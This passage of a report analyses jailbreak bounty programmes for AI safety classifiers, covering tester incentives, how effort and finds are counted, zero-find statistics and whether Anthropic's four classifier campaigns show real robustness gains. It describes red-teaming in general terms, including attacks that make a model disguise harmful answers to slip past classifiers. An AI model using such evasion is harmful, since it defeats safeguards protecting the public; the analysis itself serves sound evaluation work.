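Testers who risk losing their accounts put in less effort and report less. OpenAI requires applicants to its biology programme to have an existing ChatGPT account, and its July 2026 announcement does not mention any protection for accounts that set off its monitoring. A tester who relies on that account for work has good reason to stay well away from the limits she is supposed to explore. She might also keep quiet about an attack she developed before OpenAI accepted her, since reporting it would mean admitting she broke the ordinary terms. The problem is worse when the rules require a jailbreak to avoid detection, because a tester usually learns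 where the monitoring begins by setting it off. Anthropic has a separate version of the model for authorised testing, which should reduce this risk.

Some bans are sensible. Kahn reports that Gray Swan requires a person to direct each agent under test and bars anyone caught ignoring an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't. The company probably loses some attempts by people who would have left their agents running overnight, but keeping a contest on hacking agents under control is worth that small loss.

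### AI-assisted testing

Automated attackers add attempts at far lower cost than prizes do. Gray Swan has built one called Shade, which developers have used to evaluate frontier models. An expert who turns a method into software can also pass some of her skill to people who could not have devised it. If such AI tools spread, the gap between good and average testers should shrink for attacks the tools can carry out. The remaining advantage would then go to people who can invent new attacks or have the computing power to run more of them.

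If the unskilled attackers whom developers have in mind can run a capable automated attack program, a bounty in which most testers work by hand will underestimate the threat.

AI tools also make it easy to write a report that looks convincing. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* says that curl, a widely used open-source data-transfer program, ended its bounty in January 2026 after a surge in unreliable reports, many produced with AI. In November OpenAI began offering a 15 per cent bonus in its software security bounty for reproducible demonstrations of a flaw. Clubic notes that OpenAI did not present the bonus as a response to AI-written reports, but it should make them less attractive, because a fluent description alone does not earn it.

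The time spent checking poor reports can outweigh the benefit of the good ones. Suppose a developer receives 20 good reports and 80 poor ones, and each takes half an hour to check. The developer spends 2.5 hours checking reports for each good one it finds. If AI tools double the number of good reports but multiply the poor ones by ten, the developer has 840 to check, and the time per good report rises to 10.5 hours. A small open-source project may reasonably decide that checking reports is no longer worth the time.

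Jailbreak bounties are better placed to cope with invented reports. Anthropic grades the original exchange, so an invented jailbreak fails without taking much of anyone's time. It is harder to screen out a real exchange that an AI tool has refined until it satisfies the grader without containing much useful information. Testers in Anthropic's first campaign already did something similar by hand, and a tool with free queries and unlimited feedback could do it thousands of times. Limiting how many reports each tester may have under review would help, since people would have to choose their best work. It would also slow down the few testers who find the most, unless the developer raised the limit for those whose earlier reports had been confirmed.

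## Counting effort and discoveries

Once a developer has confirmed which reports are genuine, it can compare what the testers found with how much effort they put in. The same logs and reports can give quite different results, depending on how the developer measures effort and which discoveries it counts.

### Four measures of effort

The number of testers is the easiest measure to report but the least informative, because it counts someone who logged in once the same as someone who worked for a month. Hours worked are closer to what a real attacker would have to spend, but they are the hardest measure to observe because testers do much of their work away from the model. Counting hours also treats an expert's hour the same as a beginner's.

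The developer can count queries exactly, but the number depends heavily on how people work. Suppose one tester finds a jailbreak by hand in 50 hours with 500 queries, and another finds one in 10 hours with a script that sends 50,000. The second tester took a fifth of the time but used 100 times as many queries. If the developer gave every tester automated tools, discoveries per query could fall even as testers found jailbreaks faster.

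Prize money is a poor measure of effort because it mostly reflects success. If the testers in Anthropic's first campaign had worked just as long without producing a passing answer, the company would have paid them only the survey fees. The value of the testers' time would be a better measure, but the developer needs to know how many hours they worked to calculate it.

### How Anthropic estimated hours

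Sharma and colleagues estimated the hours worked in that campaign from usage logs. They divided time into fixed-length intervals and counted a tester as working for an entire interval if she sent at least one query during it.

The result depends on the bucket length. Suppose a tester sends queries at minutes 0, 3, 14, 15 and 47. With 5-minute buckets, her queries fall into four buckets (starting at minutes 0, 10, 15 and 45), which count as 20 minutes of work. With 15-minute buckets, they fall into three (starting at 0, 15 and 45), which count as 45 minutes. The log would look the same whether she worked steadily for 48 minutes or worked for only ten, with a lunch break in between.

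To choose the bucket length, Sharma and colleagues surveyed testers during the campaign, paying $50 per response and telling them that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported. They received 69 usable responses and picked the length that brought the model's total for those 69 people closest to their reported total. Applying that length to everyone's logs gave 4,720 hours.

The fitted length partly accounts for work away from the model, because respondents who spent a lot of time thinking between queries would have raised it. It does so only on average, so the method estimates a campaign's total hours better than any one person's. The method also assumes that people who answered the survey worked in much the same way as those who didn't.

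To gauge the uncertainty, the researchers repeatedly fitted the model to 45 of the respondents and checked it against the other 24. The usual 90 per cent interval, calculated by resampling the respondents, was far too narrow. To cover the reported total 90 per cent of the time, they had to use almost the whole range of resampled estimates, from the 0.05th percentile to the 99.95th. The resulting interval runs from 3,242 to 7,417 hours. Leaving out queries that arrived too fast for a person to have typed them moved the mean by less than 150 hours.

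The interval doesn't account for exaggeration, which Sharma and colleagues mention as a possible source of error. If every respondent overstated their hours by a quarter, the mean would fall to about 3,780 and the lower end to about 2,590, below the 3,000 hours in the paper's abstract.

### Who counts as active

The first campaign's minimum of 15 queries and three blocks excludes people who signed up but only tried the system briefly. The 5 per cent refusal cut-off that Cunningham and colleagues use is cruder, because it counts either all of a user's queries or none. A tester with 60 refusals in 1,000 queries adds 1,000 to the total, while one with 40 refusals in the same number adds nothing.

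A careful tester who develops her technique on harmless material may well fall below the 5 per cent cut-off. If her jailbreak still counts as a discovery but her queries do not count as effort, the discovery rate will be too high. The filter also depends on the safeguard, because a classifier that blocks more readily will push more users above the cut-off. This adds their queries to the total and lowers the discovery rate, even if jailbreaks are no harder to find. A developer could check how much the cut-off affects the rate by recalculating it at, say, 2 and 10 per cent.

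### Which finds to count

Two testers who independently submit the same technique have made two discoveries of one flaw. A developer should count the flaw once when listing things to fix, but count both discoveries when calculating a discovery rate, because the rate is meant to measure how often people who look will find something. However, a programme that pays only the first finder will tend to miss the second report.

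A resubmission is the same person improving the same attack, so the attack counts as one discovery, though the extra hours still belong in the total effort. Near-misses are harder to count. Under Anthropic's later definition, an attack that gets answers to six of eight questions is a high-risk vulnerability and one that gets five isn't, so a small change in grading can change an attack's classification. The developer can show near-misses by publishing how many reports there were for each number of questions answered, as Sharma and colleagues did for the first campaign.

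Testers don't report some of the jailbreaks they find because the reward is too small. When Anthropic tested its two-stage classifiers, it cut the rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions, and it required testers to document how they had developed each attack. Suppose the paperwork takes five hours and a tester values her time at $40 an hour, or $200 in total. If the developer cuts the reward for a narrow jailbreak from $1,000 to $150, she will stop reporting them, and the developer could easily mistake the drop in reports for a sign of a stronger safeguard.

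### How long a find takes

The discovery rate is the number of qualifying finds divided by a measure of effort. For example, testers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to an older version of Anthropic's classifiers, a rate of about one per 53,000 queries.

Time to first discovery is the shortest time in which anyone succeeded. It falls as more people take part, even if they are no better at the task. For example, if 100 testers start together and each makes discoveries at a constant rate, averaging one per 1,000 hours, the first discovery will come after each has worked about ten hours. Cunningham and colleagues publish the time to first discovery but rely mainly on the discovery rate, because they expect the other measures to depend much more on how much testing a system received.

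Mean time to discovery is the average time it takes to find an attack. Four attacks on the older classifiers got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail, and the testers who found them reported an average of 27 hours. Only one attack did so against a newer classifier that reads the model's answer together with the request, and it took 100 hours. Testers reported these times when they submitted their attacks, so the averages leave out everyone who failed.

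An average of this kind is too low, because the people who would have needed the longest are the likeliest to have stopped before they found anything. Suppose a campaign has ten testers:

| Outcome | Hours worked |
|---|---|
| Found a jailbreak | 10, 20, 30 |
| Stopped without a find | 5, 5, 15, 15, 25, 40, 40 |

The successful testers took 20 hours on average, but all ten testers together worked 205 hours and made three discoveries, or about one per 68 hours of work. If discoveries occur at a constant rate, 68 hours is the best estimate of the mean time to discovery, more than three times the successful testers' average.

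The seven unsuccessful testers are censored observations: the developer knows only that they would have needed longer than they worked. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who leave a study before it ends, can use this partial information without assuming a constant rate. The most common method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, uses the share of testers still working who succeeded at the time of each find. At 10 hours, one of the eight testers still working succeeded, so seven-eighths remained without a find. At 20 hours it was one of five, and at 30 hours one of three. Multiplying ⅞ by ⅘ by ⅔ gives 0.47, so the estimated chance of finding a jailbreak within 30 hours is 53 per cent. Dividing three finds by ten testers would give 30 per cent, but that counts the people who left after five hours as having worked for 30 and failed.

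The method assumes that people who stop would have been as likely to succeed as those who carry on. That is reasonable if they stop because the campaign has closed, but doubtful if they stop because they have run out of ideas. In that case, 53 per cent is too high. In this example the true share could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if none of the five who left early would have succeeded by 30 hours, to 80 per cent, if all of them would have.

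### What a campaign without finds can show

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the chance that they find none in *T* hours is e^(−*λT*). This chance is 5 per cent when *λ* is about 3/*T*. A higher rate would produce at least one find more than 95 per cent of the time, so 3/*T* is the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate when testers find none. Doctors call this shortcut the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, advise surgeons who have seen no cases of a complication in *n* patients that the risk could still be as high as 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

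Only one report in Anthropic's first campaign answered all ten questions, and the company attributed that result to a deployment error. Excluding that report, the upper limit on the rate of such reports is about 0.64 per 1,000 hours if the true effort was 4,720 hours, or about 0.93 if it was 3,242 hours. Including the report would raise the limit for 4,720 hours to about 1.0, so the decision to exclude it matters about as much as the uncertainty over the hours.

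A rate of 0.64 per 1,000 hours is about one discovery every 1,570 hours, which ten people working full time would reach in about four weeks. So even if the rate is constant, the campaign's results don't rule out that a small team with the testers' average skill would need only about a month to make one.

Upper limits are also easy to misuse when there are several. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three becomes too pessimistic when people combine risks. If a developer tests its safeguards in three domains for 1,000 hours each and finds nothing, the limit for each domain is 3 per 1,000 hours, and adding the limits gives 9. But the chance of finding nothing in all three domains depends only on the sum of their rates, and the correct limit on that sum is 3 per 1,000 hours. Comparing limits is just as risky, because a safeguard that survived 500 hours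 of testing has a limit ten times as high as one that survived 5,000, even if the two are equally strong.

How much can be learned from finding no jailbreaks depends on which jailbreak rates are being compared. If a weak safeguard is jailbroken once every 1,000 hours and a strong one once every 10,000, then finding nothing in 4,720 hours is about 70 times as likely with the strong one. If the rates are instead once every 10,000 hours and once every 20,000, finding nothing is only about 1.3 times as likely at the lower rate, so the campaign is only weak evidence about which is right.

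Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers what a whole campaign's failure to break a safeguard shows about its strength. If the campaign would break a weak safeguard 90 per cent of the time and a strong one 10 per cent of the time, a failure multiplies the odds that the safeguard is strong by nine. If the figures are 90 and 85 per cent, it multiplies them by only 1.5. To estimate how often the campaign would break a weak safeguard, Kaur recommends running the same procedure on a system known to be vulnerable, which she calls a positive control. Planted weaknesses could serve the same purpose.

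Kaur also objects to counting every attempt as a separate trial. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has in her view run one trial, because the prompts all depend on the same person's ideas. Counting the 183 active testers as trials instead, the upper limit is 3/183, or about a 1.6 per cent chance that another tester like them would succeed in a similar amount of time. Even they were not fully independent, since Anthropic gave them all the same description of the system. If they fell into groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction would reduce them to the equivalent of about 96 testers and roughly double the limit. (Kaur cautions that this correction is only approximate.)

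### Why hours per person matter

The average of about 26 hours per active tester is probably slightly too high, because the total of 4,720 hours also includes any time logged by people who did not qualify as active. Suppose an attack takes anyone 100 hours to develop, because they first have to learn how the classifiers behave. If no tester worked that long, none could have found it, even though the campaign's total was 47 times as long and would have produced dozens of finds at a constant rate of one per 100 hours. Adding another thousand people at 26 hours each would not have helped. An attack on Anthropic's newer classifier took 100 hours, which suggests the figure is realistic.

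Some testers presumably worked for much longer than 26 hours. Suppose ten of them put in 150 hours each, leaving about 19 hours each for the others. For attacks that take 100 hours, the relevant sample is those ten people. If none of them found one, the upper limit on each one's chance of success is about 26 per cent, which is not very reassuring. (The rule of three is slightly inaccurate for so few people and would give 30 per cent.) The developer could easily improve on this calculation by publishing how many testers passed 10, 50 and 100 hours.

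The rate of discovery can also fall as a person works, and *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* reports that it can fall to some extent for the whole crowd. Still, a newcomer may try something the first hundred people would never have thought of, so 100 hours from ten new testers could be worth more than another 100 hours from someone who has run out of ideas. Which effect is stronger depends on whether the remaining jailbreaks need a fresh idea or long development.

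Software data do not settle the question. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, could not rule out that people find vulnerabilities in a given piece of software at a constant rate over long periods. But he studied whole products, which new people keep examining, so the overall rate could stay constant even if each person slowed down. A jailbreak campaign with a fixed list of testers does not have the same supply of newcomers.

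### Does an unclaimed prize show what an attack would cost?

A developer that can't measure hours might try to estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak from the prize instead. If nobody claims a $35,000 prize for a universal jailbreak, perhaps finding one costs more than $35,000. Schechter originally made this argument for software in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (2002). He defined a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it, and proposed using rewards to estimate upper and lower bounds on that cost.

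To set a lower bound on its product's cost to break, a company pays for every unique vulnerability that people report and fixes each one until the reports stop. Anyone who could find another for less than the reward would profit by reporting it, so the cost to break must be at least the reward. To set an upper bound for a rival's product, the company buys a single working exploit for it. A criminal could have bought the exploit from the same tester at that price. A company whose lower bound exceeded its rival's upper bound could then claim to have the more secure product.

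Schechter also suggested starting with a low reward and raising it over time, to avoid overpaying. The tester who can find a flaw at the lowest cost can't wait long for a higher reward, because the tester with the next-lowest cost will claim it first.

In *Bug Auctions*, Ozment (2004) finds the idea valuable but identifies several problems with it. He notes that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because a tester also has to cover the risk and cost of dealing with the company. She may get a better price on the black market or prefer to use the flaw herself. She also has to learn how the product works before looking for flaws, which may deter so many people that nobody is seriously looking. If the reward is rising, testers may agree to wait, so it may remain unclaimed even when somebody is ready to claim it.

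Most jailbreak bounties meet Schechter's conditions less closely than the software market he had in mind. He wanted anyone to be able to report a flaw anonymously, so that a person who bought one cheaply elsewhere could resell it to the company. Developers instead require an application and a non-disclosure agreement. Someone who could break the model for $5,000 has no effect on whether the prize is claimed if they have never heard of the programme or the developer turned them down. An expert who could win the prize but earns more from contract work has no effect either. Offering a single prize to the first finder also departs from Schechter's rule of paying for every flaw.

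The prize may also be too small to attract testers who underestimate their chance of success. Suppose a serious attempt takes 30 hours, a tester values her time at $100 an hour, and she has a 20 per cent chance of success. Each attempt costs her $3,000, so a find costs $15,000 on average, well below a prize of $25,000. But if she believes her chance is only 10 per cent, she expects to win $2,500 for $3,000 of work and doesn't try. The prize stays unclaimed, and the developer concludes that an attack costs at least $25,000 when it costs $15,000 on average. Announcing that earlier testers found nothing makes this mistake more likely, because it lowers testers' estimates of their chances.

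A claimed prize isn't a firm upper bound on what a jailbreak costs. If ten testers each spend $3,000 worth of time and one of them wins $25,000, the find took $30,000 of work, most of it unpaid. The winner may also have been willing to sell to the developer but not to a criminal.

Application-only programmes make it easier to measure effort. Ozment notes that a company running an open market can't tell how many people are testing its product, and he suggests encouraging testers to register. An application-only jailbreak bounty already has a list of testers, along with their query logs. If nobody claimed a $35,000 prize, knowing that 40 experienced testers had each spent at least 50 hours trying would be much better evidence than the unclaimed prize alone. Even if $35,000 were a sound lower bound on the cost of a jailbreak, it would be reassuring only about attackers who could not afford to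 spend that much.

### Estimating what nobody has found

How often testers find the same jailbreak gives some indication of how many are left. If every new report repeats an old one, the testers have probably found most of what they are able to find, but there are probably many more if every report is different.

The simplest method compares the findings of two teams working separately on the same system. Suppose the first team finds eight jailbreaks and the second finds six, four of which the first also found. The second team found half of the first team's jailbreaks, so its six are probably about half of the total, which makes 12. Together the teams found ten, leaving about two undiscovered. If the overlap were three instead of four, the estimated total would be 16, with five undiscovered, so a small change in overlap can change the estimate a lot when the numbers are small.

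*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes this method, called the Lincoln index, and notes that it estimates what remains in software that isn't changing. The developer therefore can't fix the first team's discoveries before the second team starts. The teams also have to be independent. If both begin with the same well-known techniques, they will overlap heavily on the easy jailbreaks and the estimate of what remains will be too low. A variant is to plant flaws for testers to find. If the planted flaws are as hard to find as the real ones, and testers find seven of ten planted flaws and 14 real ones, there are probably about 20 real ones in all.

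Another method needs only one group of testers. Suppose a campaign receives 20 successful reports of seven different techniques. Nine reports describe one technique, four describe another, two techniques have two reports each, and three have one each. Because three of the 20 reports describe techniques reported only once, the chance that the next successful report will describe a new technique is about 3/20, or 15 per cent. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies this estimate to beta testing, to judge how likely a user is to meet a defect that the testers missed.

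They call the estimate an upper bound because it is too high on average, but it can still be too low in any particular campaign. In their simulation of 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it matched or exceeded the true figure in only 53 per cent of samples. A developer that wants a safety margin has to add one, and they point to existing formulas for this.

The method treats reports as independent draws from a fixed population, and it requires every repeat to be recorded. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas warn that public defect archives meet neither condition, since they cover many versions of a product and usually record each defect only once. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) cites another study by Ozment, who found that 14 of the vulnerabilities in a set of Microsoft security bulletins, or 7.69 per cent, had been discovered more than once.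 If each of those was found exactly twice, 168 of the 196 discoveries were of vulnerabilities found only once, which would suggest an 86 per cent chance that the next discovery would be new. But people had little reason to report a flaw again once Microsoft had fixed it, so the true figure could be much lower. A jailbreak bounty loses the same information about repeats if its organiser pays only for the first report of each technique or fixes weaknesses during the campaign.

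The estimate also applies only to what bounty testers find. A well-equipped attacker may start with a technique that these testers rarely try, and the estimate would not reflect this.

Ecologists have related methods for estimating how many species exist in total, and Böhme's *STADS* (2018) applied them to automated software testing. One common formula is S + a²/(2b), where S is the number of species seen, a is the number seen exactly once, and b is the number seen exactly twice. For the seven techniques above, this gives 7 + 3²/(2 × 2), or about nine, so roughly two remain undiscovered.

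With jailbreaks, however, somebody has to decide what counts as a species. Suppose the nine reports of the most common technique all used different wording, and the developer counted them as nine techniques instead of one. With the same reports, the number of one-off finds would rise from three to 12, the chance that the next report is new from 15 to 60 per cent, and the estimated total from nine to 51. A sensible rule would be to treat two prompts as the same technique if a single fix stops both, but the developer may not know whether it does until it has built the fix.

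There may be no meaningful total of undiscovered jailbreaks to estimate. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, uses the theory of computing to argue that the supply of undiscovered software vulnerabilities is unlimited for practical purposes, and recommends investing in fast fixes and resilient systems. If the same is true of jailbreaks, it is still worth estimating the chance that the next one found is new, but not how many remain.

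These methods rely on counting repeat discoveries, so they don't work when a campaign finds no universal jailbreaks, and finding two or three gives too few repeats. Developers could apply the methods to narrow jailbreaks, which are common enough for testers to find the same one twice, but the number of narrow jailbreaks in a safeguard may be a poor guide to the number of universal ones.

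## Comparing campaigns run on different terms

Developers often compare two campaigns to show that a new safeguard is stronger than the one it replaced. The comparison is fair only if testers searched equally hard for the same thing both times. Cunningham and colleagues provide the best public case for checking this. In January 2026, they published the discoveries and queries for four of Anthropic's systems and listed most of the terms that changed between campaigns.

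### Four systems in four campaigns

The previous system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Its replacement, the exchange classifier, evaluates the two together. In the two-stage system, which needed less compute, a small classifier passed about a tenth of traffic to a larger one. For the production system, Anthropic replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula that uses the guarded model's internal activity and takes almost no compute to run.

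| System | Guarded model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Finds per million queries | 95% interval | Reported discovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | Mean of 27 hours for the four attacks that answered all eight questions |
| Exchange | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 100 hours for the one attack that answered all eight |
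| Two-stage | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | Mean of 33 hours for all five |
| Production | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 30 hours |

Cunningham and colleagues do not give the intervals, which can be calculated from the counts if finds arrive independently at a constant rate per query (a Poisson process). They say the last-generation system had 2.2 times as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt as the exchange classifier, but the rates they report give a ratio of 2.1.

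In its public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic calls the production system "substantially more robust" and says its rate of finds is the lowest of any technique the company has evaluated. The summary reports one find in 198,000 attempts but gives no interval for that rate, and it does not mention that the bounty's terms had changed.

Anthropic did not achieve the lower rates by refusing more traffic, which is the simplest way to make a safeguard look stronger. The last-generation system refused 0.073 per cent of production traffic, compared with 0.038 per cent for the exchange classifier, 0.036 per cent for the two-stage system and 0.050 per cent for the production system.

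### What dividing by queries corrects

Cunningham and colleagues compare finds per query because the four campaigns differed so much in size that raw counts would have been misleading. Testers made 13 finds against the last-generation system and one against the production system, but they sent the production system less than a third as many queries, so the rates differ by a factor of 3.7. The two-stage system had five finds and the exchange classifier had two, but the two-stage system received 2.5 times as many queries, so their rates are almost identical.

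Cunningham and colleagues also cite the production system's minimum discovery time of 30 hours, the longest of the four, although they recognise that such times depend heavily on the size of a campaign. If a discovery took 30 hours on average against every system, at a constant rate of discovery, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take about 2.3 hours on average, while a single discovery would take 30.

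Ranking the systems by mean time gives a different order. One of the two finds against the exchange classifier took 100 hours, and the other must have taken less than 30, because otherwise the production system would not hold the record. The exchange classifier's mean was therefore between 50 and 65 hours, compared with 30 for the production system. There are too few finds for either ranking to be reliable.

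A rate per query is fairer than either, but it treats all queries as equally valuable. If testers try their best ideas first, the rate falls as a campaign goes on, which would make the last-generation system look more robust than it is because its campaign was the longest. But if testers need weeks of practice before they find anything, a short campaign may end just as they are getting good, which would make the production system look more robust than it is.

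The pace of work can also affect the number of finds per query. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the production campaign took 1,736 hours, the only total they give for any of the four campaigns. That comes to about 114 queries an hour. Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025 ran at about 81 an hour, based on the 300,000 messages and 3,700 hours reported in The Decoder's *Claude Jailbreak results are in, and the hackers won* (2025). Both totals are rough, and the two events attracted different people. But if finds come from hours of thought rather than from queries, the faster pace would lower the rate per query by about 30 per cent with no change in the safeguard.

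### What changed between the campaigns

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a campaign against classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with rewards of up to $25,000. The campaign ended on 18 May 2025, and four days later Anthropic moved the participants to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. The guarded models match those in the campaigns against the last-generation system and the exchange classifier, so these were presumably the same campaigns. Anthropic had also invited testers from its earlier programme to the Claude 3.7 Sonnet campaign, so some people probably attacked at least three generations of classifiers.

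Anthropic revised the terms before testing the two-stage system and kept the new terms for the production system. The table gives the likely direction of each change's effect on the measured rate, and it includes two changes that were not part of that revision.

| Change | Likely effect on the newer systems' rate | How the newer systems look as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum reward raised from $25,000 to $35,000 | Up, because testers work harder | Weaker than they are |
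| Higher rewards for universal attacks, lower ones for partial attacks | Down, because testers report fewer attacks with six or seven answers | Stronger |
| Compulsory account of how the tester developed the attack | Down, because reporting takes longer | Stronger |
| Reward multiplied by 1.05 for each answer with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail | Slightly down, because some effort goes into detail that the count ignores | Slightly stronger |
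| Free access in place of credits | Down, because testers send more queries of low value | Stronger |
| Four of the eight questions replaced | Up or down, depending on their difficulty | Unclear |
| Previous questions and rubrics shown to testers | Up, because submissions improve | Weaker |
| Testers carried over from earlier campaigns | Up with experience, or down if the best ones left | Probably weaker |
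| Different guarded model | Up or down | Unclear |

The cut in the bounty for partial attacks deserves the most attention, because six answers out of eight already count as a high-risk vulnerability. Under the new terms, a tester who has six has more reason to keep working towards eight. Anthropic still counts one find if she succeeds, but it counts one fewer if she fails and never reports the six.

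The 40 per cent rise in the maximum reward would have the opposite effect, increasing finds by about 8 per cent at the lower of the two reward elasticities estimated from Google's software bounty and by about 54 per cent at the higher.

The new questions could matter a good deal for moderately effective attacks. An attack with a 60 per cent chance of getting each question answered will get more than five of eight answered 32 per cent of the time. If its chance on the four new questions is only 45 per cent, that figure falls to 18 per cent. If the new questions are easier, the error is in the opposite direction.

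The last-generation system and the exchange classifier guarded different models. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to affect the comparison much, because Anthropic's first campaign suggested that the classifiers determine most of a system's robustness. That is plausible for straightforward attacks, but many of the attacks that get past these classifiers make the model disguise its answer, which also makes the answer worse. In one of the paper's tests, two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. A more capable model may still give a detailed answer while disguising it, so the same attack on the same classifiers could succeed with one model and fail with another. The detail threshold could also change if Anthropic took its baseline answers from a stronger unguarded model each time.

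### Which steps the new terms affect

The fall from 18.7 to 5.1 finds per million queries breaks down into three steps:

| Step | Fall in the rate | Published bounty terms |
|---|---|---|
| Last-generation to exchange | 2.1-fold | Same |
| Exchange to two-stage | 1.0-fold | Changed |
| Two-stage to production | 1.7-fold | Same |

Nearly all of the decline comes from the steps that Anthropic took without changing the terms. This is a better argument for the new systems than any in the paper, but it rests on very few finds. If the two-stage and production systems were equally strong, a result at least as favourable to the production system would occur about half the time.

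The changed terms do the most damage to a different claim. Cunningham and colleagues say that the two-stage system matches the robustness of the exchange classifier at less than a fifth of the cost. The evidence is that the two rates are almost equal, but testers attacked the exchange classifier on the old terms and the two-stage system on the new ones. If the new terms halved the number of finds per query, the cheaper system is only half as strong, and if they doubled it, the cheaper system is twice as strong. Even with identical terms, two finds against one system and five against the other would be compatible with the two-stage system being anywhere from ten times weaker to six times stronger. (Experts working outside the bounty did jailbreak it, but nobody has reported how they would have fared against the exchange classifier.)

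### How much could be chance

All four intervals overlap, and the production system's interval of 0.1 to 28.1 finds per million queries includes the last-generation system's rate of 18.7. But two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to test the difference directly.

If two systems are equally strong per query, every query is equally likely to produce a find, whichever system receives it. The last-generation and production campaigns had 14 finds between them, and 22 per cent of their combined queries went to the production system. If the two systems were equally strong, the production system would have about three of the 14 finds on average, and the chance of it having one or none would be about 15 per cent.

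| Compared with the last-generation system | Finds expected if equally strong | Actual finds | Chance of a result this low | Ratio of the old rate to the new | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange | 3.7 | 2 | 0.25 | 2.1 | 0.5 to 19 |
| Two-stage | 8.1 | 5 | 0.11 | 2.1 | 0.7 to 7.6 |
| Production | 3.1 | 1 | 0.15 | 3.7 | 0.6 to 157 |
| All three newer systems together | 12.4 | 8 | 0.045 | 2.3 | – |

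None of the newer systems differs convincingly from the old one when tested alone. The production system could be anywhere from somewhat weaker than its predecessor to more than a hundred times as strong.

Pooling the three newer systems brings the chance down to 4.5 per cent, just inside the usual 5 per cent limit. This is the best statistical evidence that Anthropic made progress, but it shows at most that the newer systems are stronger as a group. It is weak evidence about the production system, which accounts for only one of the group's eight finds. The test is also one-sided, so it ignores the possibility that the newer systems are worse, and allowing for that roughly doubles the figure.

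The finds are also not independent, because a tester who beats a classifier once will often submit a second attack built on the same idea. If every successful tester had submitted exactly two, the variance of the counts would double and the pooled figure would rise from 4.5 to about 12 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many testers were behind the 13 finds, so the size of this effect is unknown.

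The same arithmetic applies to the strongest-sounding claim about the production system, that nobody found an attack that made it answer all eight questions at half detail. Testers found four such attacks in 695,000 queries to the last-generation system. At that rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.1 on average, so testers would have about a 32 per cent chance of finding none in a system no better than the old one.

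The standard also differs between systems. For the two-stage system, the corresponding claim is only about detail similar to an unguarded model's, which is harder for testers to reach than half that level of detail. A reader comparing the results could easily mistake the two claims for equivalent ones.

### How many finds a comparison needs

A developer needs about 70 finds in total to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a twofold difference between two systems, assuming equal numbers of queries and a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The four campaigns together produced 21. If the old system yields 18.7 finds per million queries and the new one yields half that, reaching 70 would take about 5 million queries, three times as many as the four campaigns received combined. Detecting a fourfold difference takes only about 20 finds.

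According to Kaur, an evaluator using a fixed set of test prompts needs 299 prompts without a harmful answer to rule out a harm rate of 1 per cent in one model. To have an 80 per cent chance of noticing that a new model has halved that rate, the evaluator needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, or 12 times as many. A campaign can therefore be large enough to support a useful claim about one safeguard but far too small to show that it is better than the previous one.

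Every improvement to a safeguard means testers find fewer high-risk vulnerabilities, which makes the next improvement harder to demonstrate. Counting these vulnerabilities will probably stop being a useful way to compare systems long before the systems are good enough. Developers will need measures that vary more from tester to tester, such as how many questions each tester got the system to answer.

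### How much bias would erase the difference

Larger samples would reduce the effect of chance but would not correct for the changed terms. To assess their influence, it helps to estimate how strongly the terms would have to favour the newer systems to account for the whole difference.

If the new terms cut counted finds per query 2.1-fold, to a little under half, the two-stage and last-generation systems are equally strong. For a cut that large, testers would have to have held back about six attacks on top of the five they submitted. For the production system, the terms would have to cut finds per query 3.7-fold, but because that campaign was small, this takes only about three missing reports.

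Changes to a bounty's terms could produce a 2.1-fold difference under ordinary assumptions. Nine of the last-generation system's 13 finds answered only six or seven questions. If Anthropic had run that campaign on the new terms, and the lower payments had led testers to withhold half of those nine, the count would have been 8.5 and the rate 12.2 per million queries. If free access had also led testers to send 40 per cent more queries (the gap in pace between the public challenge and the production campaign) without finding anything extra, the rate would have been 8.7, almost the same as the two-stage system's 8.8.

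Different assumptions would restore the two-stage system's advantage. If the larger maximum reward had brought in 54 per cent more finds, the old system's rate on the new terms would have been about 13.5 per million, making the two-stage system about one and a half times as strong. Accounting for the disclosed rubrics would widen the gap further. Nobody outside Anthropic can say which set of assumptions is more accurate. Anthropic could partly answer this from its logs of how many queries per hour testers sent before and after access became free.

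The production system's advantage is harder to explain by bias alone. Under the assumptions that eliminate the two-stage system's lead, the production system would still look 1.7 times as strong as the last-generation system. But that figure is based on a single find, and a second find would have lowered it to 0.9.

### When attack success rates can be compared

Researchers have the same trouble with automated jailbreaks, which they usually rank by attack success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) set two conditions for comparing these rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its own quantity accurately (measurement validity).

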